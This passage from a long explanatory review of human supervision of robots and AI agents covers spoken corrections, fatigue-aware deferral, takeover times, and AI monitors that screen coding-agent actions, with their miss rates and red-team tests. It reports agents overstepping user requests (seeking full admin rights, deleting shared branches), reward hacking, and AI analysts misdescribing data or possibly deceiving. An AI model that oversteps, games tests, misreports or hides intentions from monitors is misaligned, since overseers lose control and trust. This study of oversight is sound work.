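A verbal correction can change a robot's plan or adjust its movement. *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses verbal corrections to change the plan. One network chooses a short instruction based on the scene, such as "pick up the bag", and a second network turns it into arm movements. When a person speaks, their words temporarily replace the first network's instruction. The software later retrains that network to choose similar instructions in similar situations. The method works like HG-DAgger, except that the person intervenes by speaking instead of steering.

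On long two-armed tasks such as packing a bag, success rose from 15 to 50 per cent with live spoken corrections. After retraining on those corrections, the robot reached 45 per cent by itself. But a spoken correction works only if the second network can already perform the movement. Shi and colleagues first had to record remotely operated demonstrations of many skills, including small adjustments, and they recorded more when they noticed that the robot lacked one. Collecting the spoken corrections required no steering because people had already steered the robot to record the demonstrations.

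The person doesn't always have to speak while the robot is moving. In *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (2023), the user stops the robot and explains what it should have done. A language model then replaces the actions recorded before the stop with ones that fit the explanation, and the policy trains on the result. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), when a step fails, the person gives advice, such as to grasp a cup from the top, and the system stores it in a skill file that it can reuse on a related task.

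Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, adjust the movements of a VLA policy without retraining it. A person watches a recording of a failure and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts this into an axis, a direction, a size and a time window. On later attempts, the software adds a small downward movement to the policy's own actions during that window.

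They tested this on a real robot arm after moving its base, which made it miss its grasps. In each of two conditions with familiar objects, success rose from 10 to 30 out of 30 attempts. With a new object, it rose from 2 to 24. Each sentence took 40 to 80 seconds to write and served ten attempts, or 4 to 8 seconds of writing per attempt. That is little time, but the researchers wrote the sentences themselves, and newcomers might need longer or judge the size of the error less well.

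A fixed correction can also spoil attempts that would have succeeded. In a simulated task of putting a mug in a microwave, one sentence fixed 5 of the 9 failures but ruined 8 of the 41 successes, so successes fell from 41 to 38 out of 50. The method works best when the robot makes the same error every time. The policy also learns nothing from it, so a new task or another move of the base requires a new sentence.

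To find out how many failures a sentence could fix, Kwon and colleagues classified the simulated instructions on which two VLA policies failed:

- **Misunderstanding the task (47 and 50 per cent):** The robot takes the wrong bowl when asked for the middle one.
- **Failing to recognise the object (25 and 22 per cent):** It picks up a can instead of the milk.
- **Misjudging the movement (23 and 22 per cent):** It reaches the right object but moves too far or not far enough.
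- **Losing the plan (5 and 7 per cent):** It completes the first step and abandons the second.

A small added push can correct only misjudged movements. As expected, the method had no effect on folding a shirt or stacking boxes, which failed in all 30 attempts with and without it. One person did all the classifying, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but it is still useful to separate misjudged movements from other failures. If a robot that understands spoken instructions reaches for the wrong bowl, describing the right one differently might correct it, while a downward push would only help it grasp the wrong one.

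Kwon and colleagues also asked GPT-5 mini, a small model, to watch the failures and write corrections. It rescued none of the failed runs in up to ten attempts each. The prompt was simple, so this result doesn't rule out a stronger model doing better. But the researchers point to tests in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot directly and, though it understood the tasks, still misjudged lift heights and timing. For now, a person's sense of how far the gripper missed seems hard to replace.

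### Sharing control

The supervisor can also steer while the policy keeps running. This is particularly useful for robot hands with many joints, where a sudden change of control can cause a failure. An operator wearing sensor gloves might have their hand open while the robot is gripping a drill. If the robot immediately copies the operator's hand, it drops the drill.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hand-in-the-Loop*, avoid this by copying only the changes in the operator's finger positions after the intervention begins. Their system has two modes. In *full takeover*, the operator's commands dominate. In *copilot* mode, the policy remains in charge and the operator adds small corrections. The arm's target is

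target position = policy's target + gain × speed of operator's wrist × length of timestep

If the policy would move the hand 2 centimetres forward and the operator adds half a centimetre to the left, the arm does both. When the operator's wrist stops moving, the correction fades.

Two operators tested the new way of controlling the hands. They picked up and placed a set of small parts in 42.8 seconds on average, compared with 52.9 seconds under ordinary remote control, and retried one grasp instead of eight over ten attempts. They picked up a drill in 14.4 seconds instead of 15.5, but pressed its trigger in only eight of ten attempts, compared with all ten under ordinary control. These times start with the operator already in control, so they exclude time spent watching and switching.

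Li and colleagues then trained policies on one additional hour of each type of recording. The policies trained on interventions generally completed more of three long tasks than those trained on new demonstrations. The copilot recordings gave the best results overall. Li and colleagues suggest that these recordings stay closer to the situations the policy reaches alone.

An hour of demonstrations and an hour of intervention recordings can take different amounts of human effort, because the operator steers throughout the demonstrations but the intervention recordings include stretches when the robot works alone. Li and colleagues also did not measure workload. Copilot mode requires smaller movements, but the operator has to anticipate the policy while correcting it, and sharing control could lead to the overcorrection that Kelly and colleagues warned about. Both modes still require the operator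 to keep watching, which is the most tedious part of the job.

### Judging recordings later

Feedback that takes less effort than a takeover saves no labour if the supervisor gives it in addition to takeovers. Suppose that after each of 20 takeovers, the supervisor spends six seconds rating how serious the mistake was, so that the software can give serious mistakes more weight. The ratings add two minutes to the ten spent steering. They also distract the supervisor from the robot just after it has resumed control.

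The supervisor could instead rate recordings later. A reviewer can pause, replay an unclear moment, take a break, or skip the long stretches when the robot is waiting. One person can also review clips from several robots without responding to all of them at once. Kwon and colleagues' written corrections already work this way, and so could most ratings and comparisons.

How much time this saves depends on what the reviewer is asked to do. Shi and colleagues found it laborious to mark the start and end of every skill in a recording, so they had operators describe each skill aloud just before performing it. Deciding whether a ten-second clip shows a dropped cup is much easier. Reviewing clips in short batches would also help, since someone who watches uneventful clips for an hour may miss failures just as a live supervisor does.

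Delayed review cannot stop a robot from spilling a beaker, and someone may still have to be nearby to reset the scene. The clips also go out of date, because the policy may be making different mistakes by the time a person rates them.

### Which feedback suits which failure

Less demanding feedback can replace a takeover when the robot can already behave correctly. If it sometimes succeeds, success-or-failure ratings can help it learn which actions to repeat. If it chooses the wrong object or the wrong next step, a spoken instruction may be enough, provided it has the skill to follow it. If it moves competently but passes too close to people, they can teach it what they prefer by comparing clips of its movements.

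When a movement is nearly right, the best choice depends on whether the error repeats. A written correction suits a gripper that always stops two centimetres too high. If the error varies between attempts, a live nudge in copilot mode works better. Predictive preference learning works best when the software can predict where an action will lead, as with a car drifting towards a barrier.

A robot that has never made the necessary movement usually needs a demonstration or a full takeover. If the supervisor can spot mistakes but steers badly, RLIF is a better choice than copying the corrections, although the robot may need more practice to find a good movement. Where a mistake could cause injury or expensive damage, the supervisor still needs to intervene immediately, regardless of which feedback the policy later learns from.

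## Should a robot ask less often when its supervisor is tired?

Feedback that takes less effort than a takeover may delay a supervisor's fatigue but won't prevent it. Late in a shift, the supervisor may have become worse at helping when a robot asks.

Researchers study a general form of this problem under the name *learning to defer*. A system has to answer a series of cases, and for each one it can give its own answer or hand the case to a person. In the standard version, it should hand over a case when

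the person's chance of being right ≥ the system's chance of being right

For example, a program that is 70 per cent sure that a tissue sample is healthy should ask a pathologist who is right about 85 per cent of such samples, but should give its own answer if the pathologist is right about only 65 per cent. Most methods assume that the pathologist is as reliable on the 200th sample as on the first.

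If the pathologist tires, the program can lower the number on the left side of the rule. But if the requests themselves cause the fatigue, comparing the two chances is no longer enough, because a request that is worthwhile on its own can still do harm by making later answers worse.

### When each request lowers the quality of later answers

Suppose a robot could make 100 requests during a shift, 10 of which concern real failures, and 8 of those 10 are among the 20 requests it ranks riskiest. If it sends only those 20, the supervisor stays fresh and catches 95 per cent of the 8 failures, or 7.6 on average. If it sends all 100, the supervisor tires and catches 60 per cent of the 10 failures, or 6 on average. The robot therefore prevents more failures by asking less, even though it never reports 2 of the 10.

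Small changes to the numbers reverse the result:

| | Failures stopped with 20 requests | Failures stopped with 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| Supervisor tires less and catches 80% in 100 requests | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Only 5 failures are among the 20 ranked riskiest | 4.75 | 6.0 |

With the original ranking, asking more is better if the supervisor catches more than 76 per cent of the failures in 100 requests. The last row shows a danger for robots in new surroundings, where risk scores often become less reliable.

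The same reasoning applies to a single request. Suppose each request lowers the supervisor's catch rate by 0.2 percentage points for the rest of the shift, and the robot's later requests will include 8 real failures. An extra request then causes the supervisor to miss 0.002 × 8, or 0.016, more failures on average. If the supervisor currently catches 90 per cent of failures, a request with a 5 per cent chance of concerning a real failure prevents 0.045 failures on average and is worth making, while one with a 1 per cent chance prevents only 0.009 and is not worth making.

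Near the end of the shift, with one failure still to come, a request needs to prevent only 0.002 failures on average to be worthwhile. Even if the supervisor now catches only 60 per cent of failures, the request with a 1 per cent chance of failure prevents 0.006, so it is now worth making. Fatigue alone is therefore a poor reason to ask less often, and how much attention the robot will need later matters more.

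There is some evidence that frequent requests can make people less willing to help later, but it does not cover the accuracy of their help. In *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021) had 140 people do maintenance jobs in a virtual office, where a robot sometimes asked them to lead it to a room. The robot asked in one to five of every five encounters, depending on the participant. Frequent asking made no significant difference when people had free time, but it made them less likely to help when they were busy. The participants were bystanders with no duty to help, so a paid supervisor would probably refuse less often, but might still answer less carefully.

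### FALCON

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, describe a system called FALCON that takes the effect on later answers into account. It decides who should label each image in a series of 100 or 200:

1. FALCON receives the next image and the number of images it has already given to the person.
2. It chooses either the person or an image classifier to label the image.
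3. If it chooses the person, the number goes up by one, and a fatigue curve sets the person's chance of being right.
4. It receives a reward of 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise.

FALCON learns by reinforcement learning, because each choice affects the accuracy of later labels. The fatigue curve has two parts, where n is the number of images the person has labelled:

- **Warming up:** accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (n / n_peak)²
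- **Tiring:** accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + exp[k × (n − n_mid)])

Here n_peak is the number of images at which accuracy peaks, n_mid is the midpoint of the decline, and k sets its steepness. With one of the paper's example settings and a series of 200 images, accuracy starts at 90 per cent and peaks at 100 per cent after 10 images. It then falls to about 98 per cent after 50 images, 85 per cent after 75 and 72 per cent after 100, approaching a floor of 70 per cent.

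An engineer also sets a lower and an upper limit on the share of images sent to the person, such as 55 and 65 per cent. During training, a penalty grows whenever the average share falls outside these limits. The engineer therefore decides roughly how often FALCON asks, while FALCON learns which images to ask about and when. To find the best number of requests, the engineer has to try several limits and compare the results.

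Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four other methods on photographs of objects, photographs that evoke emotions, slides of colon tissue and microscope images of collagen fibres. They averaged accuracy over every division of labour, from the person labelling everything to the classifier labelling everything. FALCON beat the best of the other methods by 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

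They also tested three patterns of fatigue on the photographs of objects. These are the average accuracies when each method had trained on the pattern it would face:

| Simulated person | FALCON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% accurate | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| Warms up, then gradually tires | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| Falls from above 90% to below 50% within 80 steps | 72.4% | 67.4% |

FALCON's advantage grew with fatigue, as expected if the method manages fatigue well. Sharing the work between the person and the classifier was more accurate than leaving it all to either one when the person tired, but not when the person stayed accurate.

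All the people in these experiments were simulated, including the one in what Zhang and colleagues call a real-world human study. They took a curve from a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which the rate of correct recalls fell from 78 to 66 per cent over 100 readings, and applied it to a simulated person labelling colon tissue. FALCON again did best, which shows that it can handle a decline seen in real people, but it did not send cases to real radiologists. The mammogram readers may also have become more cautious, whereas the simulated person only makes more random errors.

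FALCON's model assumes that only the cases handed to the person are tiring, that all of them are equally tiring, and that nobody recovers before the next session. A person supervising a robot can also tire from watching it or from other work between requests, and asking less often would not prevent that. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a person approving software agents' actions and also found it safer to ask about some actions than about all of them, with the best results at 64 to 72 per cent, but it too assumed its fatigue curve.

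### An expert whose accuracy drifts

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) assumes that a person's accuracy changes with time, regardless of how many requests the person receives. Asking less often can't keep such a person accurate, but the system can avoid asking when their accuracy is low. One version of the method learns a separate rule for each position in a session. Another uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier cases, including whether the person's last observed answer was right.

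For their first test, Mou and colleagues used records of 2,571 online workers who had each labelled 200 small photographs. Only 18 workers lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of this short task. The researchers chose three of the 18 and simulated experts with the same accuracy curves. One was almost perfect for about 120 images and then declined sharply. Another had a brief lapse and recovered, and the third declined in the second half before partly recovering.

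The recurrent version raised combined accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points for the three experts, compared with a system that ignored time. When Mou and colleagues replayed the workers' real answers, the gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last could be due to chance. The replay is better evidence than a simulated curve because it includes the images that each worker actually found difficult. But the workers had given their answers years earlier, so the replay can't show how people respond to being asked more or less often.

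The recurrent version lost less than 0.4 points when it was given no information about whether the person was correct. Most of the gain came from learning when that person tended to make mistakes. A robotics laboratory might therefore do almost as well with a timetable based on each supervisor's usual pattern as with constant monitoring, if the pattern is similar from day to day.

A second test used chest X-rays and a simulated radiologist, whose accuracy followed a weekly pattern taken from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists. The trainees' drafts generally matched the final reports less closely as the day went on. When Mou and colleagues scaled this pattern to a realistic range of accuracy, the drift was too small to change which cases the system should hand over, so they amplified it. With this larger drift, their method raised the system's AUROC from 0.79 to 0.84 (0.5 is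 chance and 1 is perfect). In a third test, on hateful social media posts with invented accuracy curves, the recurrent version gained between 0.9 and 1.4 percentage points.

For robot supervision, it matters more that the drift had to be amplified than how large the gain was. Under the standard rule, fatigue changes the decision only if it makes the person less likely to be right than the system. A robot that has jammed a peg may have almost no chance of freeing it alone, so even a very tired supervisor would be worth asking.

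### A physical robot that asked less

Jiang and colleagues provide evidence from a real robot, though they did not study fatigue. Twenty people supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area, and also checked the objects it had detected. Each person did three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with alerts from a fixed rule, and one with alerts from the learned rule that predicts whether help will be useful.

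| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | not applicable | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored, in square metres | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| NASA-TLX workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Based on these averages, the learned rule sent about one fewer useful alert per session and about five fewer useless ones. The robot explored more, and participants reported less workload. But workload was highest with no alerts at all, and participants said that alerts reduced their need to keep checking the robot. A robot that sends fewer alerts to spare its supervisor could therefore make the job more tiring if the supervisor no longer trusts that no alert means no problem.

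The study's ten-minute sessions are too short to show whether the best number of alerts falls during a shift. Its results support choosing requests more carefully for every supervisor, tired or not.

### Estimating fatigue and noticing recovery

To adapt to fatigue, the robot first has to detect it. Counting requests is easy, but if the count only went up, the robot would treat a supervisor who has just had lunch as exhausted.

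Tracking the supervisor's mistakes is more direct, but someone or something has to judge each answer. This is harder for a takeover than for an image label, because a takeover can free the peg and still scratch the table. A few difficult robot failures in a row can also cause mistakes that look like fatigue. And if the robot learns about the supervisor's accuracy only by asking, it can't notice a recovery once it has stopped asking. Mou and colleagues suggest making occasional requests to check. A robot could do this safely by showing the supervisor a recorded clip with a known outcome.

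Cameras and body sensors don't require an answer from the supervisor, but their signals can have causes other than fatigue. In *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots*, pupil measurements suggested that mental load was lower when people were further from the robot, and that it may have fallen as they became familiar with the task. Software that treated smaller pupils as a sign of fatigue could therefore mistake the effects of distance or practice for tiredness. *A Vision Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues* (2026) uses visible behaviour during assembly work, such as hesitation or frequent switches of attention. Such behaviour can suggest a specific remedy, such as a slower handover, but it is used to measure workload, and a bored supervisor may be tired without being busy.

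Any of these records could also help an employer monitor or discipline staff. Mou and colleagues recommend using records of correctness only for deciding whether to defer. Deleting the fatigue estimate at the end of each shift would help enforce that limit. It would also give supervisors less reason to hide their fatigue, and hiding it would make the estimate less accurate.

### The danger of staying silent

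A classifier that doesn't ask for help can still give its own answer, which may be good, but a robot that is about to drop a beaker may have no good action available. If the robot has a 10 per cent chance of saving the beaker by itself and a tired supervisor has a 40 per cent chance, it should ask. A strict limit on requests could stop it from asking if it had already used up its allowance on minor problems.

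When its supervisor is tired, a robot should ask less often only about situations it can probably handle or where mistakes would be easy to fix. Above a set level of danger, it should ask or stop regardless of how tired the supervisor seems. The supervisor should also be able to overrule the fatigue estimate, because a robot that wrongly discounts its supervisor's judgment loses a check on its own mistakes.

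A robot's policy learns from corrections during training, whereas the classifiers in FALCON and the drift experiments don't improve from the person's answers during a session. Asking less often may therefore slow the robot's learning and prolong the supervision, but asking a tired person may add bad corrections to the data. One way to avoid both problems is to let the tired supervisor rescue the robot, then keep the correction out of the training data until someone has reviewed it.

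### Pausing the robot or calling someone else

FALCON and the method from Mou and colleagues choose between one person and the system. A robot may also be able to wait while its supervisor rests, or call another person. Mou and colleagues say their method could be extended to send each case to whichever of several experts is currently most reliable, but they did not test this.

In an invented example for comparing the options, half of a robot's requests come in situations that would end in failure without help. Each failure wastes 20 minutes, and helping takes 1 minute. A tired supervisor prevents 60 per cent of the failures, and a rested one prevents 95 per cent. A colleague needs 3 extra minutes to understand the situation.

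| Response to a request | Average time lost |
|---|---|
| The robot continues alone | 10 minutes |
| The tired supervisor helps | 5 minutes |
| A rested colleague helps | 4.5 minutes |
| The supervisor helps after a break | 1.5 minutes, plus the break |

A 15-minute break saves 3.5 minutes on each later request, so the lost time is recovered by the fifth. This assumes that the break fully restores the supervisor and that only one robot has to wait. If the supervisor looks after twelve robots, the same break loses 180 minutes of robot time, which takes 52 requests to recover. It would then be better for a colleague to take over the whole fleet for a while, since the colleague could get oriented once and then handle many requests.

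Pausing also works only if the robot can wait safely, which a car in moving traffic often can't. Slowing down is sometimes a compromise, though the work then takes longer. The adaptive robot in *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* ran at about two thirds of its normal speed on average. If a robot can neither stop safely nor slow down enough, a rested person has to be ready to take over before the current supervisor becomes too tired to help.

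## Can people supervise agents that are faster or more capable than they are?

Even a rested supervisor can fail. The agent may do harm before the supervisor can react (a limit of *speed*) or produce more than anyone can read (a limit of *volume*). The supervisor may also see a mistake without recognising it, or recognise it without knowing a better action (a limit of *competence*).

Limits on a supervisor's reaction time, understanding and reading capacity need different remedies. Slowing an agent down gives the supervisor time to react but doesn't help if the supervisor cannot understand the agent's work. Hiring a second reader halves the amount each person has to read without making either of them react faster.

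### How long people take to react

Driving researchers have measured reaction times in detail, because a car that hands back control has to give the driver enough time to take it. Liang, Calvert and van Lint reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2026). They define takeover time as the time between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. They cite an analysis of 520 cases in which it averaged 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 100 kilometres per hour covers about 76 metres. Averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers are much slower than average, so a car designed for the average driver would give them too little time.

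Drivers also need time to steady the car. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and another 3.89 seconds to regain control, though regaining control took as long as 21.2 seconds. Yet two cars tested in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* requested a takeover only about half a second before they left their lane. Even an alert driver who relied on that warning would probably have been too late.

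Liang and colleagues found that drivers take over better when a warning gives them more time than they need, but worse when it gives them far too much. Drivers may also mistake a very early request for a false alarm. The researchers propose predicting how long a driver will need to take over and adding a margin.

Unlike a car in traffic, a software agent can usually wait for a person to respond before it acts, for example before it deletes a database. Pausing before irreversible actions is therefore a good remedy when agents act faster than people can supervise them, and such actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses about a million actions by agents that run on Claude, the company's AI model. Only 0.8 per cent of them appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

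If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and pauses before the 0.8 per cent classified as irreversible, it pauses 80 times. At 30 seconds each, those pauses take 40 minutes of a person's time. Fifty such agents would need about 33 hours of attention a day, so pausing gives people time to review each action but can create more reviews than one person can handle. It also requires a person or system to recognise irreversible actions in advance. Claude made the classifications behind the 0.8 per cent figure, and a series of reversible steps can still add up to lasting damage.

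### How much people can read

METR, an organisation that studies the capabilities and risks of AI systems, faced an extreme case of the volume limit. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in one evaluation exchanged over 70,000 messages and files within a few days. Spending 10 seconds on each would take one person about 194 hours, or nearly five 40-hour weeks. Ten seconds may be enough for a short message but is far too little for a file.

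The investigators also had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, many of them millions of *tokens* long. Tokens are the fragments of words that language models process, and a million of them make roughly 750,000 English words, which take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If every record were a million tokens long, reading them all once would take 65,000 hours, or more than 32 years of full-time work.

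More people could share the reading, but each would then know only part of what happened. A message might look harmless to someone who has not seen the reply. Fan-out, the number of agents one person can keep working, also falls if the person needs an hour to understand what an agent has been doing.

Volume is a problem in ordinary work too. At OpenAI, the number of code changes submitted for review each week more than doubled over about nine months. The company warns that review can quickly become the bottleneck.

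### How people supervise coding agents

Developers of coding agents have unusually detailed data on how people supervise fast software. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads files, edits code and runs commands. The user can approve its actions one at a time, or let it work and interrupt it when something goes wrong.

This is supervision of use, because an approval determines whether a command runs but doesn't change the model. It becomes supervision of training only if the developer later uses the approvals, rejections or corrections to update the model.

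In Anthropic's February data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work Claude does between one user message and the next.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users shift from approving each action to monitoring and stepping in.

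This is plausible, but the figures don't show how closely those users were watching. Someone who approves every action can reject a bad one before it starts, so they have less need to interrupt. Many interruptions have little to do with danger. In 17 per cent of them, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to continue alone.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. However, a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off, so nobody approves the individual commands.

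To test attention more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

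A check by an AI model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, and did equally well in long sessions. The testers blocked only six commands that the check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. The decline during a session resembles the vigilance decrement, the drop in detection as people monitor something for a long time. But after 50 harmless requests, a tester also has good reason to expect another harmless one. The published results omit how often testers rejected safe commands, so readers cannot distinguish declining attention from growing reluctance to object.

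If a developer trained a model on these approvals, 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands would enter the data as acceptable. These labels could be harder to question than a robot supervisor's silence, because a person actively approved each command.

### When the agent is already better than its supervisor

A supervisor who reads every command carefully may still not know which ones are wrong. If the supervisor replaces the agent's action with a worse one, an agent that learns to imitate the replacement will perform worse.

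A weaker supervisor can still be useful in the right places, as in this invented example:

| Situation | Share of cases | Agent succeeds | Supervisor succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 98% | 85% |
| Unusual | 10% | 40% | 70% |

The agent succeeds in 92.2 per cent of cases overall and the supervisor in 83.5 per cent. Learning to copy the supervisor everywhere lowers the agent's success rate to 83.5 per cent, but copying the supervisor only in unusual situations raises it to 95.2 per cent. The supervisor therefore has to know when to leave the agent alone. As the agent improves, copying the supervisor helps in fewer situations, and eventually it may help in none.

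Reinforcement learning from outcomes needs only a reliable way to recognise success, such as checking that a peg is in its hole or that a program produces the right answer, so the supervisor doesn't have to be able to do the task well. The agent can learn a solution that no person would have thought of. But training reinforces whatever passes the test, including a program with a security hole that the test doesn't cover. The Road Runner program that scored points by dying exploited a similar gap between the reward and what its designers wanted.

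Learning from preferences only requires people to judge results, so a person who could not write either of two programs may still be able to tell which is better. Occasional errors matter little if they are independent. If each person chooses the better program 60 per cent of the time, the majority of 101 people will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if the worse program looks more polished and has a flaw that people cannot see, each person might choose correctly only 40 per cent of the time. The majority would then be right only about 2 per cent of the time, and collecting more opinions would make the result worse.

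Some evidence suggests that people can direct an agent without being able to do its work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude rated each user's knowledge of the task and judged whether the session succeeded. *Verified success* also required firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached it in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users with intermediate knowledge or better. Among sessions that produced code, the rate was 34 per cent for people in software occupations and 29 per cent for everyone else.

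A working knowledge of the problem therefore seems to matter more than being able to write the code. But success is judged partly by the user's confirmation, so a session can count as a success even if it leaves an error that neither the tests nor the user noticed. The study is better evidence that people can get useful work from an agent than that they can catch its mistakes.

### Supervising goals instead of steps

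People already leave most of the details to coding agents. In the same study, Anthropic found that users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. On average, each user message led to around ten actions by Claude. Reviewing a plan can therefore replace many separate approvals.

People also seem to pay more attention to plans. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of permission requests. Many presumably reject a plan because they prefer another approach or have changed their minds, so the difference does not show how many more dangers they catch. But a rejection rate of 39 per cent is hard to explain if people approve plans out of habit.

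A supervisor who reviews only an agent's goals can miss a harmful step in a good plan. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. In another case, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate versions of a project's code. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only local copies. Both requests were reasonable, so reviewing them would not have prevented the mistakes.

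An agent's goals therefore need to come with limits on the steps it can take to reach them. OpenAI does this with Codex, its coding agent, which can take everyday low-risk actions freely inside a restricted environment but stops for review before taking higher-risk ones.

The agent can also ask when a goal is unclear. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. But an agent that asks often can still fail without alerting anyone, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

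### Letting an AI system choose what people see

An AI monitor can review an agent's actions and send only the doubtful ones to a person. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe such a system at OpenAI. They illustrate it with a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex:

- **9,280 actions** stayed inside the restricted environment and needed no approval.
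- **713 actions** went outside it, and the AI reviewer approved them.
- **4 actions** were rejected by the reviewer, after which the agent found a safer alternative.
- **3 actions** were rejected by the reviewer and led the agent to stop and ask the user.

Judging all 720 actions manually would have taken the user six hours at 30 seconds each. The AI reviewer leaves the user only three cases to judge, so they can spend ten minutes on each. Real problems should also make up a larger share of those three cases than of the original 720 actions, which gives the user less reason to approve them out of habit.

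Data from real use also favour AI review. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. However, an AI model graded the harm, and people who chose the automated check may have been doing different kinds of work.

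The case against this arrangement is that it moves the trust from the agent to the monitor. The user never sees the 713 approved actions, so any dangerous ones among them go ahead. If the monitor has to flag a problem before a person can catch it, then

share of problems caught = share the monitor flags × share of those the person recognises

If the monitor flags 83 per cent of problems and the person recognises 90 per cent of those, together they catch about 75 per cent. Even a perfect reviewer could catch only 83 per cent.

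That figure comes from an earlier Anthropic test, in which the automated check missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic says the check should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. That advice is compatible with the poor performance of its paid testers, since careful review differs from answering dozens of requests in the middle of another job.

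A monitor that sends fewer cases to people usually misses more problems. Anthropic's check first uses a quick filter, which flagged 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 per cent of unauthorised ones. A slower second stage then rechecks the flagged actions, which reduced false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. If people reviewed everything the first filter flagged, they would see about ten more of every 100 unauthorised actions, but they would also get about 850 false alarms per 10,000 ordinary actions instead of 40.

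METR's investigators ran into the same problem when they used AI agents to search the records and select passages for people to read. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another described nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. METR could not rule out deliberate deception, because the analysis relied on one of the models under investigation.

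Yet METR says people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI help. The investigators checked what they could and otherwise had to defer substantially to the AI analysts.

One advantage of an AI monitor over a human reviewer is that developers can easily test it on thousands of cases with known answers. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested Anthropic's automated check with simulated attacks, some of which it kept secret from the company. After Anthropic improved the check, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. But such tests cover only the kinds of failure somebody has thought of. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer offers no guarantee of security and is not designed to protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions.

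### Critique and debate

An AI critic looks for faults in an agent's work and leaves the decision to a human reviewer. This can help when the agent is more capable than the reviewer, because checking a specific objection is often easier than finding the fault. If the critic reports that a program crashes when a list is empty, the reviewer can run the program with an empty list.

OpenAI uses an AI model trained to review code to check every proposed change to its code. Letting the model search the whole codebase and run programs helped it find more faults and raise fewer false alarms. Its designers favour settings in which its comments are likely to be worth reading, which saves people time but probably means that it leaves out some doubtful cases.

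A person can check a critic's objection, but a finding of no faults is harder to interpret. The work may be sound, or the critic may have missed a fault that the agent also missed, which is more likely if both are versions of the same model.

In a *debate*, two AI models argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. The aim is to reduce a question too difficult for the person to one they can check. Suppose the models disagree about whether a 5,000-line program is secure. One points to a line that accepts any password, and the other has to explain why that is safe. The person can then judge a single line instead of the whole program.

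Debate works only if the truth is easier to defend than a convincing falsehood. That may not hold if the decisive step requires knowledge that the person judging lacks, since they may choose the more persuasive model. If both models make the same mistake, neither will point it out. Automated code review is already in everyday use, while debate is still mainly a research proposal, so there is much less evidence about how well debate would help people supervise working agents.

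### Random audits

Like random checks on a robot, random audits can find problems that no monitor has flagged. If people check a random 1 per cent of actions, the chance of finding a single fault is 1 per cent. With 100 independent faults, the chance of finding at least one is

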